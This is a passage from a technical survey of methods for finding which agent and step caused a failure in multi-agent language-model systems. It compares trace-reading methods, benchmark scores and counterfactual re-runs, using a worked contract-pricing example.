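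In and colleagues also suggest that repeated sampling captures different perspectives. They found that combining models from different companies improved the rankings, which fits this explanation, but combining several answers can also improve rankings by canceling out random mistakes. Raising the temperature, which makes the models' outputs more random, had little effect. On a version of the score that gives more weight to steps with high agreement, GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 at both the lowest and highest temperatures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.587 at the lowest and 0.592 at the highest.

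Missing information also lowers scores. Fuller records helped GPT-4o find the labelled step in TraceElephant, even though each run still had only one correct label. Accepting only one step per run as correct probably penalises some reasonable answers, as the comparison of origins with human labels also suggests, but the evidence doesn't show that this is the main reason for the low scores.

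## Finding the responsible step by reading the trace

An investigator who has chosen a rule for assigning blame still has to find the responsible step. Reading traces by hand is slow, so a developer with hundreds of failures will want a language model to do it. Current models can often name the right agent, but on long traces they miss the step labelled as responsible more than half the time, so their answers are best treated as hypotheses to test.

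### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, tried three ways of asking a model to identify the decisive error. Each can fail on turn 3 of the contract run for a different reason.

In the **all-at-once** method, the model reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step. It sees both the contract's "excluding 20% tax" and the researcher's message at turn 3, but the message is literally true, so the model has to notice that something is missing. It could instead blame turn 4, where the first wrong number appears, or turn 5, where the careless approval happens. A strong model would probably find the right step in a six-turn trace. In a trace of 100 steps, the contract text and the message may be far apart, with many other mistakes around them.

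**One step at a time.** The model reads the trace from the beginning, checks each step for a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds. It will miss the mistake in turn 3 unless it compares that turn with both the contract and the firm's question. If it notices the missing tax only at turn 4, it will blame turn 4, because it doesn't go back to earlier steps. It can also stop too early, at turn 1, if it thinks the planner should have asked about tax there.

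In halving, the model decides whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, then reads only that half and repeats the process. This is quick, since a trace of 128 steps needs only seven decisions. But the wrong total, the missed check and the wrong report are all in turns 4 to 6. If the model chooses that half, it can't return to the message in turn 3. If it chooses turns 1 to 3, it has to judge the message without seeing what the analyst did with it.

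### The scores in 2025

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems. Captain-Agent assembled 126 of these systems, and their traces have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs are by Magentic-One and have 5 to 130 steps. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on these short and long traces, in percent. Where a cell has two figures, GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task for the first but not for the second.

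| Method | Agent, short | Agent, long | Step, short | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Halving | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

Reading the whole trace at once was the best method for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while going one step at a time was best for finding the responsible step, with 14.2%. These are the paper's headline results, averaged over the four conditions. On short traces, when the model didn't know the correct answer, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing.

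Knowing the correct answer helped in 9 of the 12 comparisons in the table. In the contract run, a model that knew the answer was $57,600 could work out that the total was missing a factor of 1.2 and look for the step where it was lost.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps one at a time. Step accuracy on long traces rose to 12.3%, but the combined method used about 149,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per trace, compared with 17,000 for reading the whole log once.

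Even the weak methods were somewhat useful. When the model read the whole log, it picked a step within five steps of the labeled one in 43.1% of the long traces, although that 11-step window covers all or most of the shortest of these traces. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures across the Magentic-One runs. A developer could therefore learn which agent to work on first, even though many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

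### Newer models on the same benchmark

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on Who&When. These are the results for the large commercial models, in percent.

| Model | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
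| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The paper doesn't give the size of the test sets, but the percentages fit 63 short traces and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. If so, one long trace changes a score by 3.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 has the best step accuracy on long traces, but it found the responsible step in only one more trace than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did (11 versus 10 each). GPT-5.6 Terra's lead on short traces is also a single trace. These differences are too small to show which of the three models is best.

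It does show a large improvement since 2025, when the best step accuracy Zhang and colleagues reported for long traces was 13.8%, from OpenAI's o1 reading one step at a time. Different prompts or an easier selection of traces could explain part of the rise. Zheng and colleagues give an average length of 29 steps for the long traces, whereas *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives 51.6 for the full set of 58. But accuracy has also risen on the full set, where Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than those in the table, found the labelled step in 27.6% of traces with a plain prompt.

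The responsible agent is still much easier to identify than the responsible step. On the long traces, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 23 times out of 28 and the right step only 10 times. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable, since each trace has only a single label.

### Following information between steps

Turn 3 looks wrong only beside the text it was based on. Several newer methods therefore work out which earlier steps each step relied on before they ask what went wrong. *DeFA* does this in five stages:

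1. A model finds patterns in the log that connect steps, such as a tool request and its result, and a program links every matching pair. The model then adds links based on meaning, for example where a calculation uses a number from an earlier message.
2. If the trace is long, the method divides it into segments. The model reads one segment in full beside summaries of the others.
3. The model goes through every step and lists those that may have broken a requirement of the task.
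4. For each suspect, it traces where the faulty information came from and whether later steps used, amplified or corrected it.
5. It compares the suspects and chooses the one whose correction would have saved the run.

In the contract run, someone who notices the missing tax might first suspect turn 4. The link back to turn 3 shows where the analyst got the price, and the link from turn 3 to turn 2 shows that the contract contained the tax.

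*DeFA* was tested on Who&When and on 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. According to *ReCast*, Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures. Its creators made each one by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed. The table compares *DeFA*'s step accuracy, in percent, with that of the same model reading the whole trace at once.

| Model | Who&When, plain prompt | Who&When, DeFA | Pro, plain prompt | Pro, DeFA |
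|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 52.7 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7 | 48.9 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8 | 50.0 | 71.7 | 77.7 |

The gains of about 34 points on Who&When probably overstate DeFA's advantage, because the plain-prompt scores are suspiciously low. Qi and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the Who&When traces with a plain prompt, and their results work out to about 35% over the whole benchmark, rather than 14.7%. Many of the plain prompt's misses in the *DeFA* test were also close. If an answer one step away from the label counts as correct, GLM-5.2 scores 46.7% with the plain prompt and 57.1% with DeFA, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to 10. A more informative comparison is with other elaborate methods, the best of which DeFA beat by 7.6 to 9.8 points on Who&When, depending on the model.

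The links between suspects seem to matter. When the final judge received the same suspects without the links, GLM-5.2's step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. But even the full method found only 17.2% of the labelled steps in long traces, those with 33 to 130 steps.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) adds a check that suits misleading messages particularly well. The method first estimates which earlier steps each step depended on. For the most likely pairs, it then checks whether the later step used the earlier one faithfully and within the task's requirements. It classifies the later step as introducing an error, passing on an existing one, repairing one, or doing nothing wrong. Finally, it uses these findings and the whole trace to choose the responsible step, which can still be any step in the trace.

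In the contract run, the check would ideally find that turn 3 dropped a condition from turn 2, and that turn 4 passed on an error from an earlier turn. An investigator needs to make this distinction between the researcher and the analyst.

On 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and Who&When Pro, the method found the labelled step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than having the same model read the whole trace at once. Links alone gave mixed results, but adding the findings about how each step used its source raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs where Guo, Long and Zhang tested this. This fits the result from *DeFA*, whose links also include an explanation of how the later step used the information.

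*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the same general idea. It reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When, but every method's step accuracy was still well below its agent accuracy.

### Sorting errors by what became of them

A failed run usually contains many mistakes that had nothing to do with the failure. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs, and the annotators found 381, or 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the mistakes other than the one critical error in each run, and another 6.6% remained but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the count.

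Their method, TrajDebug, follows each mistake to see what became of it. A model first looks for steps that conflict with the task, the earlier trace or their own reasoning. It must quote both the faulty statement and the text it conflicts with, or the method drops the accusation. It then groups repeated appearances of the same mistake and sorts them into four states:

| State | Still a suspect? |
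|---|---|
| Repaired without lasting harm | No |
| Repaired, but only after using up more than half of the run | Yes |
| Never repaired, with a visible effect on later steps or the result | Yes |
| Never repaired, but without a visible effect | No |

Finally, the model chooses among the remaining candidates. The missing tax would still be one of them, because nobody added it back and the final total omits it. But the model might miss the omission at turn 3, because the method requires it to quote a faulty statement and "The contract costs $4,000 a month" is true. It might not find a conflict it can quote until turn 4. For omissions, the prompt should also let the model quote the information that the sender left out.

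Qi and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of traces, including 486 failures they annotated themselves. Of these, 400 were customer-service runs and 86 were coding runs averaging 120 steps. With Qwen3-235B as the model in both cases, average step accuracy rose from 25.7% with a plain prompt to 34.1% with the method. On the coding runs, it rose from 17.4% to 24.4%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, came close to this with a plain prompt. It averaged 31.3% and trailed TrajDebug by only a quarter of a point on the customer-service runs. A developer should therefore try a stronger model before building an elaborate pipeline around a weaker one.

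Qi and colleagues also turned each diagnosis into advice and had the agents retry the failed tasks. The average success rate over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. With advice from a plain-prompt diagnosis, it rose to 87.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the more accurate method. Some of it may come from giving the agent another try.

### Training a model on labelled failures

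Labeling enough failures by hand for training is too expensive, so *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used programs to label more than 2,000 failures in two ways.

For failed runs, a model given the right answer proposed a small correction to each step in order. The program re-ran the task after each correction and labelled the first step whose correction led to success. For successful runs, the program damaged a randomly chosen step and labelled that step if the run then failed.

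They used these labels to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming the right step and the right agent. On Who&When, the trained model beat DeepSeek-R1 by about 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.2%. These figures compare it with larger, prompted models that are now old, not with Qwen3-8B before training. Still, a small specialised model could compete with the large general ones of 2025, which matters to a firm that wants to keep its traces on its own computers.

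High scores on damaged runs may be a poor guide to how well a method finds misleading messages in natural failures. In the *DeFA* tests, a plain prompt found about 70% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro but less than 20% of the labelled steps in Who&When. The gap is still large with the 35% that Qi and colleagues' results imply. One likely reason is that a planted error sits in a run that was otherwise going well, while in a natural failure the method must choose among several real mistakes. A planted error can also be a plain falsehood, which is easier to spot than an omission like the one in turn 3.

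### Marking a stretch of the run

Some investigators don't need an exact step. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark of 148 agent traces, tests whether models can locate problems within a trace. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark for research agents, whose logs contain many harmless failed searches and abandoned guesses.

They divided each log into spans, which are continuous stretches of work on one goal, such as checking a source. Experts then marked the spans that introduced, relied on or repeated a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. Two language models had suggested candidates beforehand, which may have influenced what the experts noticed. The benchmark has 1,000 runs with an average of 12 spans each.

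Their method, DRIFT, lists each claim the agent made, along with where it first appeared, where the agent began to rely on it, and which later spans used it. It then checks whether the trace supports each claim and marks the spans where the agent committed to an unsupported one. In the contract run, the claim would be that $4,000 is the full price. It first appears at turn 3, and the team begins to rely on it at turn 4.

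The table gives two scores in percent. F1 is high only if a method marks most of the faulty spans without marking many sound ones. First-error accuracy is how often a method finds the earliest faulty span.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, plain prompt | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
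| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

DRIFT is much better at finding places where a run went wrong than at finding the first error. On the harder 400 runs, its first-error accuracy was at most 12%. Spans can also be too coarse for tracing messages. If one span covered both turns 2 and 3, correctly identifying that span wouldn't show whether the researcher misread the contract or left out the tax.

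General-purpose coding agents were less reliable at reading traces. Using Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 from 21.9% to 29.8%, but using Codex lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 22.5% to 12.1%. Instructing the model to follow claims seems to help more than adding a coding agent.

### What small models encode but don't answer

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the information it needs. Zheng and colleagues looked inside seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, while the models processed Who&When traces. They took the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to pick out the labelled step from those numbers. With x as the standardised activations, the probe gives each step the score

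s(x) = w · x + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

The probe found the labelled step more often than the best of three prompting methods for every model. On short traces, its step accuracy was 36.5% to 47.6%, compared with 11.1% to 23.8% for prompting. On long traces, its accuracy was 17.9% to 28.6%, compared with 3.6% to 17.9% for prompting.

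The evidence doesn't establish Zheng and colleagues' claim that this is a gap between what a model knows and what it says. The probe learned from labelled traces, while the prompted model did not. The probe could have learned that labelled steps tend to come at certain positions or from certain agents, without any information about what caused the failure. A classifier that used only position and speaker would help to rule this out, but the paper doesn't include one. Zheng and colleagues also tested probes at many places in each model and don't explain how they chose the one to report. If the choice depended on the test traces, the scores are too high.

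A second experiment adds some support for the idea. The researchers identified attention heads, small components of the model, that tended to focus on the labelled step, and fed the step those heads picked out into the components that produce the answer. This "grafting" improved step accuracy over the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and trace length, although one improvement was only a single trace. The model can therefore make some use of the signal, but the researchers still needed labelled traces to find the right heads.

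Neither technique is a practical substitute for a good reader of the trace yet. Both need access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 also did better with an ordinary prompt than any of the small models did with a probe, and nobody has shown that the same gap exists in models as large as those two.

### Using a model's answer

Models often get close to the right step without identifying it, so it makes sense to ask them for a shortlist. In the *DeFA* tests with GLM-5.2, the labelled step was among the suspect steps passed to the final judge in 83.2% of runs, but the judge picked it in only 52.7%. How much work a shortlist saves depends on its length, since a list of every step would always contain the right one.

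A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Give the model the full trace, each agent's duties and the rule of blame. Include the correct answer if it is known.
2. Ask for at most three suspects. For each, the model should quote the message, quote what the sender had seen, list the later steps that used the message, and say whether anyone corrected it.
3. Repeat the request several times in fresh conversations, preferably with models from different companies, and count how often each step appears.
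4. Check the quotations against the trace and drop any suspect without support. Read the steps just before and after each remaining one, because a near miss is common.

The evidence for the third step is thin. Both *DeFA* and the study by Qi and colleagues used settings meant to make a model give the same answer every time, so their results don't show whether repetition helps. Combining models from different companies did improve the rankings of faulty steps in a study by In and colleagues. But models can still agree on the wrong step, since they may all pick the first visibly wrong number.

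For the contract run, the shortlist might look like this:

| Suspect | How often named | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 4 | 5 of 5 | The total lacks tax, but the analyst had seen only "$4,000 a month". | Inherited the error |
| Turn 3 | 4 of 5 | The contract reads "excluding 20% tax", and the message leaves this out. Turn 4 starts from its figure. | Keep |
| Turn 5 | 3 of 5 | The checker could open the contract but checked only the multiplication. | Keep |

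In this example, the quotations show that the step most often blamed is the wrong one. They also show that the researcher had seen the tax and that the analyst used the incomplete price. They can't show that the analyst would have added the tax if turn 3 had mentioned it.

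## Testing a suspected message by changing it and running the task again

Counterfactual re-runs, in which turn 3 is changed to mention the tax, can show whether the analyst would then have added it. If the corrected runs usually succeed and runs with the original message usually fail, the message made the difference. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank this kind of evidence above evidence that a later step relied on the message, because a step can rely on a message that doesn't affect the outcome.

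### The procedure

With a tool such as AGDebugger, the investigator would:

1. Restore the state saved just before the analyst received turn 3, and change only that message, to "The contract costs $4,000 a month, excluding 20% tax".
2. Let turns 4 to 6 run afresh. The recorded versions are no use here, because the old sum was a response to the old message.
3. Repeat this many times, then do the same number of runs from the same point with the original message.
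4. Compare the two success rates.

The unchanged runs are necessary because a failed run may succeed on a second try even if nothing is changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures how often this happens. In its benchmark, a model reads a failed run from a simulated shop's back office, picks one step and replaces the action there. The original agent then carries on from that step five times. The model's score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate of five runs that start from the same step with the original action.

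Canale and Soulis chose 62 failures that looked stable. With nothing changed, the agent succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average when restarted just before its first irreversible action, but 27.7% of the time when restarted from a random step. Without controls, an investigator could have credited those successes to a useless edit. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the controls, though the differences between models could be due to chance.

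The controls should also start from the same step as the edit. In one run, unchanged restarts succeeded zero out of five times from step 34, three out of five from step 42, and one out of five from step 43. Restarts with one model's correction at step 42 never succeeded, which is worse than with no correction, although five restarts are too few to be sure of the difference.

### Which change to make

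| Change to turn 3 | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct it | "The contract costs $4,000 a month, excluding 20% tax" | Whether a sound message would have saved the run |
| Remove it | The analyst receives nothing | Whether the team does better without the message |
| Replace it with neutral text | "I have finished looking at the document" | Whether the content matters, when a message still arrives |
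| Reword it | "The monthly price of the contract is $4,000" | Whether new phrasing, or editing as such, changes the outcome |

Removing a message gives the least clear result. If the analyst gets no price, it may ask for one and learn about the tax, or it may give up, so a failure after removal doesn't rule out the message as the cause of the original failure. Replacing the message with neutral text avoids some of this problem because the analyst still gets its turn as usual.

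It helps to compare several kinds of edit. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tests sentences in the summaries that agents write for their successors. The successor runs four times each with the original summary, with the suspect sentences replaced by neutral filler of similar length, and with those sentences deleted. As a control, the researchers also edit an unrelated sentence. If only the edits to the suspect sentences change the successor's behaviour, the cause is probably the content of those sentences rather than the editing itself.

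*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses rewording as its main experiment. The researchers reword one player's speeches in a social-deduction game and replay the day from a saved point. They compare the result with replays that keep the original wording, because their model can answer the same prompt differently even on its least random setting.

An investigator can also keep a message's text and change its apparent source, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) suggest in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They describe an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. Another option is to put an error into a sound message, as Gong and colleagues did when they reversed the conclusions of correct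 drafts.

### The contract run, repeated 50 times

Suppose the investigator runs the contract task 50 times under each of four conditions. The counts are invented.

| Condition | Successes | Success rate | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 4% | – | – |
| Turn 3 corrected | 46 | 92% | +88 | 79 to 97 |
| Turn 3 reworded only | 3 | 6% | +2 | −7 to 11 |
| Turn 5 redone | 15 | 30% | +26 | 12 to 40 |

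In the last condition, the team restarts just before turn 5 and the checker gets an instruction to compare the answer with the contract. This condition needs its own unchanged runs from turn 5. We assume that 2 of those 50 runs also succeed.

With p₁ as the success rate after the edit, p₀ as the unchanged rate and n runs of each, the approximate 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n].

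For the correction this is 0.88 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.04 × 0.96/50), or 88 points plus or minus about 9. The formula is rough when a rate is close to 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which works better for such rates, gives about 74 to 94 points, so the conclusion doesn't change.

Correcting turn 3 makes nearly every run succeed. Rewording it has no detectable effect, so the problem is the missing tax rather than the phrasing. Redoing the check helps less, and reading the 35 failures can help the investigator find out why. The checker may have ignored the instruction, or it may have opened the contract and approved the answer anyway. If it opened the contract in only 16 runs and 15 of those succeeded, the check works and the developer needs a better way to get the checker to do it.

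Both changes have a real effect, so the choice between turns 3 and 5 still depends on the investigator's rule of blame.

### Why the right answer at turn 6 proves nothing

Now suppose the investigator pastes "The contract will cost $57,600" into turn 6. All 50 runs succeed, an even larger effect than correcting turn 3. But the same edit would also have made the run succeed if the analyst had multiplied by eleven or the researcher had opened the wrong contract. Because the edit works whatever went wrong, its success can't be used to identify the cause.

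Putting the total into turn 3 has the same flaw, since it would leave the analyst nothing to work out. A fair correction contains only information the sender had when it wrote the message. The investigator can add "excluding 20% tax", which the researcher had read at turn 2, but not the yearly total, which the researcher had not calculated.

Changing a late step can repair a run without revealing what caused the failure. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6.1 Sol change only the last step of each run, the success rate rose by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when the model could choose the step. They therefore describe their score as a measure of effective intervention, not necessarily of where a failure began.

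### Testing one suspect in each attempt

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated the procedure for teams of agents. Their method works as follows:

1. A model divides the log into separate attempts at the task, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model forms a hypothesis by naming a suspect agent and step and giving a reason.
3. The model turns the hypothesis into an edit, which is either a better instruction from the orchestrator to another agent or a revised plan.
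4. The team resumes from the edited step. It does this three times to reduce the effect of chance.

Dividing the log into attempts matters because each attempt can contain its own mistake that makes it fail. Ma and colleagues found that any one of several edits could repair the same failed task.

An edit can also fix one fault and leave another. To detect this, a model extracts up to five milestones from a human-written solution, and another model counts how many each run reached. If A is that count and K is the number of milestones, then

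progress = [A(edited run) − A(original run)] ÷ K.

In the version of the contract run where the analyst also multiplies by eleven, the milestones could be finding the price, adding the tax and multiplying by twelve. The original run reaches one of them. Correcting turn 3 gives $52,800, which is still wrong, but the run now reaches two. The progress score is 1/3, so the edit gets some credit.

Each hypothesis then receives one of four verdicts:

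- **Validated:** at least two of the three runs succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the edit and gain more than 20% progress.
- **Refuted:** fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the edit without gaining that much.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on Magentic-One, using tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks of questions that require web research. They also tested it on a team of agents solving mathematics problems from GSMPlus. GPT-4o powered the agents and wrote the edits.

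| Tasks | Attempts edited | Runs that succeeded | Average progress | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 0% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed levels | 99 | 17.6% | 8.8% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 15.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

On the harder tasks, most tests were inconclusive. In one case, the web-browsing agent couldn't follow the edited instruction to jump to the bottom of an article because it could scroll only one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent a tool for reaching the bottom of a page and improved how it read PDFs, DoVer could solve three tasks whose tests had been inconclusive. An inconclusive test can therefore reveal that an agent lacks an ability, even though it doesn't show which agent misled another.

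A refuted hypothesis is also useful. In another case, the model attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a data file, and the edit was an instruction to open that file. The agent had already opened the file, and the new runs failed again, so an investigator could drop that explanation and look elsewhere.

The validated hypotheses are harder to trust because Ma and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original failure, not with fresh unchanged runs. If an unchanged run succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least two of three such runs succeed by luck is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. That is about 19% for p = 27.7%, the rate for random restarts in ReplayRCA, and 1.4% for p = 6.9%, a rate that Canale and Soulis cite from another dataset. Without knowing p for these tasks, we can't tell whether luck explains many of the validated hypotheses or almost none.

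There is better evidence that editing the middle of a run is worthwhile. Ma and colleagues also tried two other methods on the 26 failed GAIA runs of mixed levels: having a model criticise and revise the final answer, and passing that criticism to the team for one more round. Neither method made any of the runs succeed.

### Trying several replacements for every step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test every step except the last, so they don't need a suspect to begin with. Their method is for single agents. A model writes K small corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success:

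score(step) = 1 if at least one of the K replacements leads to success, and otherwise 0.

They used K = 3. When several replacements worked, they kept the one that changed the fewest words.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How they checked the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | They ran the program |
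| SealQA Hard (web research) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| MedBrowseComp (medical research) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | A model predicted the outcome |

The reported total is 555 repairs in 1,299 failures (42.7%), but only the 201 on MBPP came from real execution, and the rest were predicted. The published MBPP counts are also inconsistent, because 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, but there are only 947 problems. People checked 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks and confirmed 90.9% and 86.2% of those they could judge. The predictions therefore seem fairly reliable, but a predicted success is still weaker evidence than an actual one.

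The model that wrote the corrections also saw the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues hid the answer, the share of successful corrections fell by 21 points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, hardly changed on GSM8K, and rose by 6 on MBPP. They argue that the answer helps narrow the search when no program can check a repair. That may be true, but some of the repairs on SealQA Hard probably depended on information the agent didn't have.

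Counting a step as responsible after a single success can also produce false positives when later steps vary at random. The contract team succeeds 4% of the time without help. If a step is harmless, the chance that at least one of three replacements succeeds is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. If none of the first five turns mattered, testing them all this way would still flag at least one about 46% of the time.

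Bonagiri and colleagues also report that 68% to 84% of the steps they flagged, depending on the benchmark, had a replacement that reversed the outcome. By their definition, every flagged step has such a replacement, so the figure should be 100%. The shortfall may mean that some successes didn't recur when the task was run again. The measure also can't show whether the failure began at the flagged step.

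### Letting an agent choose again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps everything before a step, has the same model produce that step again, and lets the run continue, so nobody has to write a correction. Repeating this many times for each step shows how often the failure would have happened anyway. The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on.

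Suppose the researcher mentions the tax in half of its new attempts at turn 3. With the invented counts, redoing turn 3 would lead to success in about 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 4% = 48% of runs. Redoing the planner's harmless request at turn 1 would give the same 48%, because the researcher then redoes turn 3 as well. Any step before the real mistake can therefore look like the cause of the failure.

Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, the last point where choosing again still rescues the run. Redoing turn 4 or 5 leads to success only 4% of the time. With 50 runs, that is too close to zero to count, so under this rule, turn 3 is to blame.

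But the answer can change with the number of runs. With 500 runs, a 4% success rate would be clearly above zero, and an investigator following the rule would blame turn 5 instead. The investigator could prevent this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to count. The method also misses consistent errors. If the researcher left out the tax every time, redoing turn 3 would never help, and the investigator would have to substitute a corrected message.

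Shah tested the method only on artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model where the middle step decided the outcome, the method identified that step. This shows that the calculation works as intended, but not how well it works on real agents.

### Sharing the blame between a message and a missed check

Testing one step at a time also gives odd results when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the contract run fails only if turn 3 misleads the analyst and the checker misses the error at turn 5. Let M stand for the misleading message and C for the missed check, and let v be the probability of failure when only the listed mistakes are present:

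v(none) = 0, v(M) = 0, v(C) = 0, v(M and C) = 1.

Correcting either the message or the check while the other stays bad lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0, so each gets full blame and the total is 2 for a single failure. Starting from a run with neither mistake doesn't help, because adding either one alone leaves the probability of failure at 0, so both get zero blame.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the orders in which the mistakes could be added:

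| Order | Added by the message | Added by the missed check |
|---|---|---|
| Message, then missed check | 0 | 1 |
| Missed check, then message | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each mistake gets half the blame, and the shares add up to the one failure.

Shah checked this on an artificial model with two interacting steps and an irrelevant third. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they added up to 0.909. The exact values are 0.455 for each interacting step and 0.91 in total.

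In practice, the shares may be unequal. To calculate them for the contract run, the investigator needs one more condition, with turn 3 corrected and turn 5 redone. Suppose 47 of 50 runs under that condition succeed. The failure rates are then 96% with neither change, 8% with only turn 3 corrected, 70% with only turn 5 redone, and 6% with both changes.

- Turn 3's share is the average of 96 − 8 and 70 − 6, which is 76 points.
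- Turn 5's share is the average of 96 − 70 and 8 − 6, which is 14 points.

The shares add up to the whole drop from 96% to 6%. Turn 5 gets a small share because the redone check usually failed to catch the error. A more reliable check would get a larger share, so the shares depend on which fixes the investigator tried.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra suspect. Two suspects need four conditions, but all six turns would need 64, or 3,200 runs at 50 runs per condition. Shah therefore samples some of the possible orders, and it makes sense to calculate shares only for a short list of suspects.

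### How much re-running improves attribution

Chen and colleagues tested whether re-running helps a model find the labelled step in TraceElephant. GPT-4o first read the trace and named up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. The method then replayed the run, changed the input to the suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved.

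| | Reading only | Reading and re-running |
|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Agent accuracy | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Step accuracy, correct answer unknown | 26.1% | 27.6% |

The gain of three points in step accuracy, a relative improvement of 10%, amounts to about six more correct answers among the 220 runs.

The gain may have been small because of limits in this version of the method rather than in re-running generally. The method could choose only among the suspects that GPT-4o had already named. It also stopped after three steps, because Chen and colleagues had found that even good corrections often didn't make a long run succeed. The test shows whether the edit improved behaviour over those three steps, not whether it would have prevented the failure. Three steps would be enough to reach the final report in the contract run, but they might reveal very little in a run of 100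 steps.

### Limits and how to deal with them

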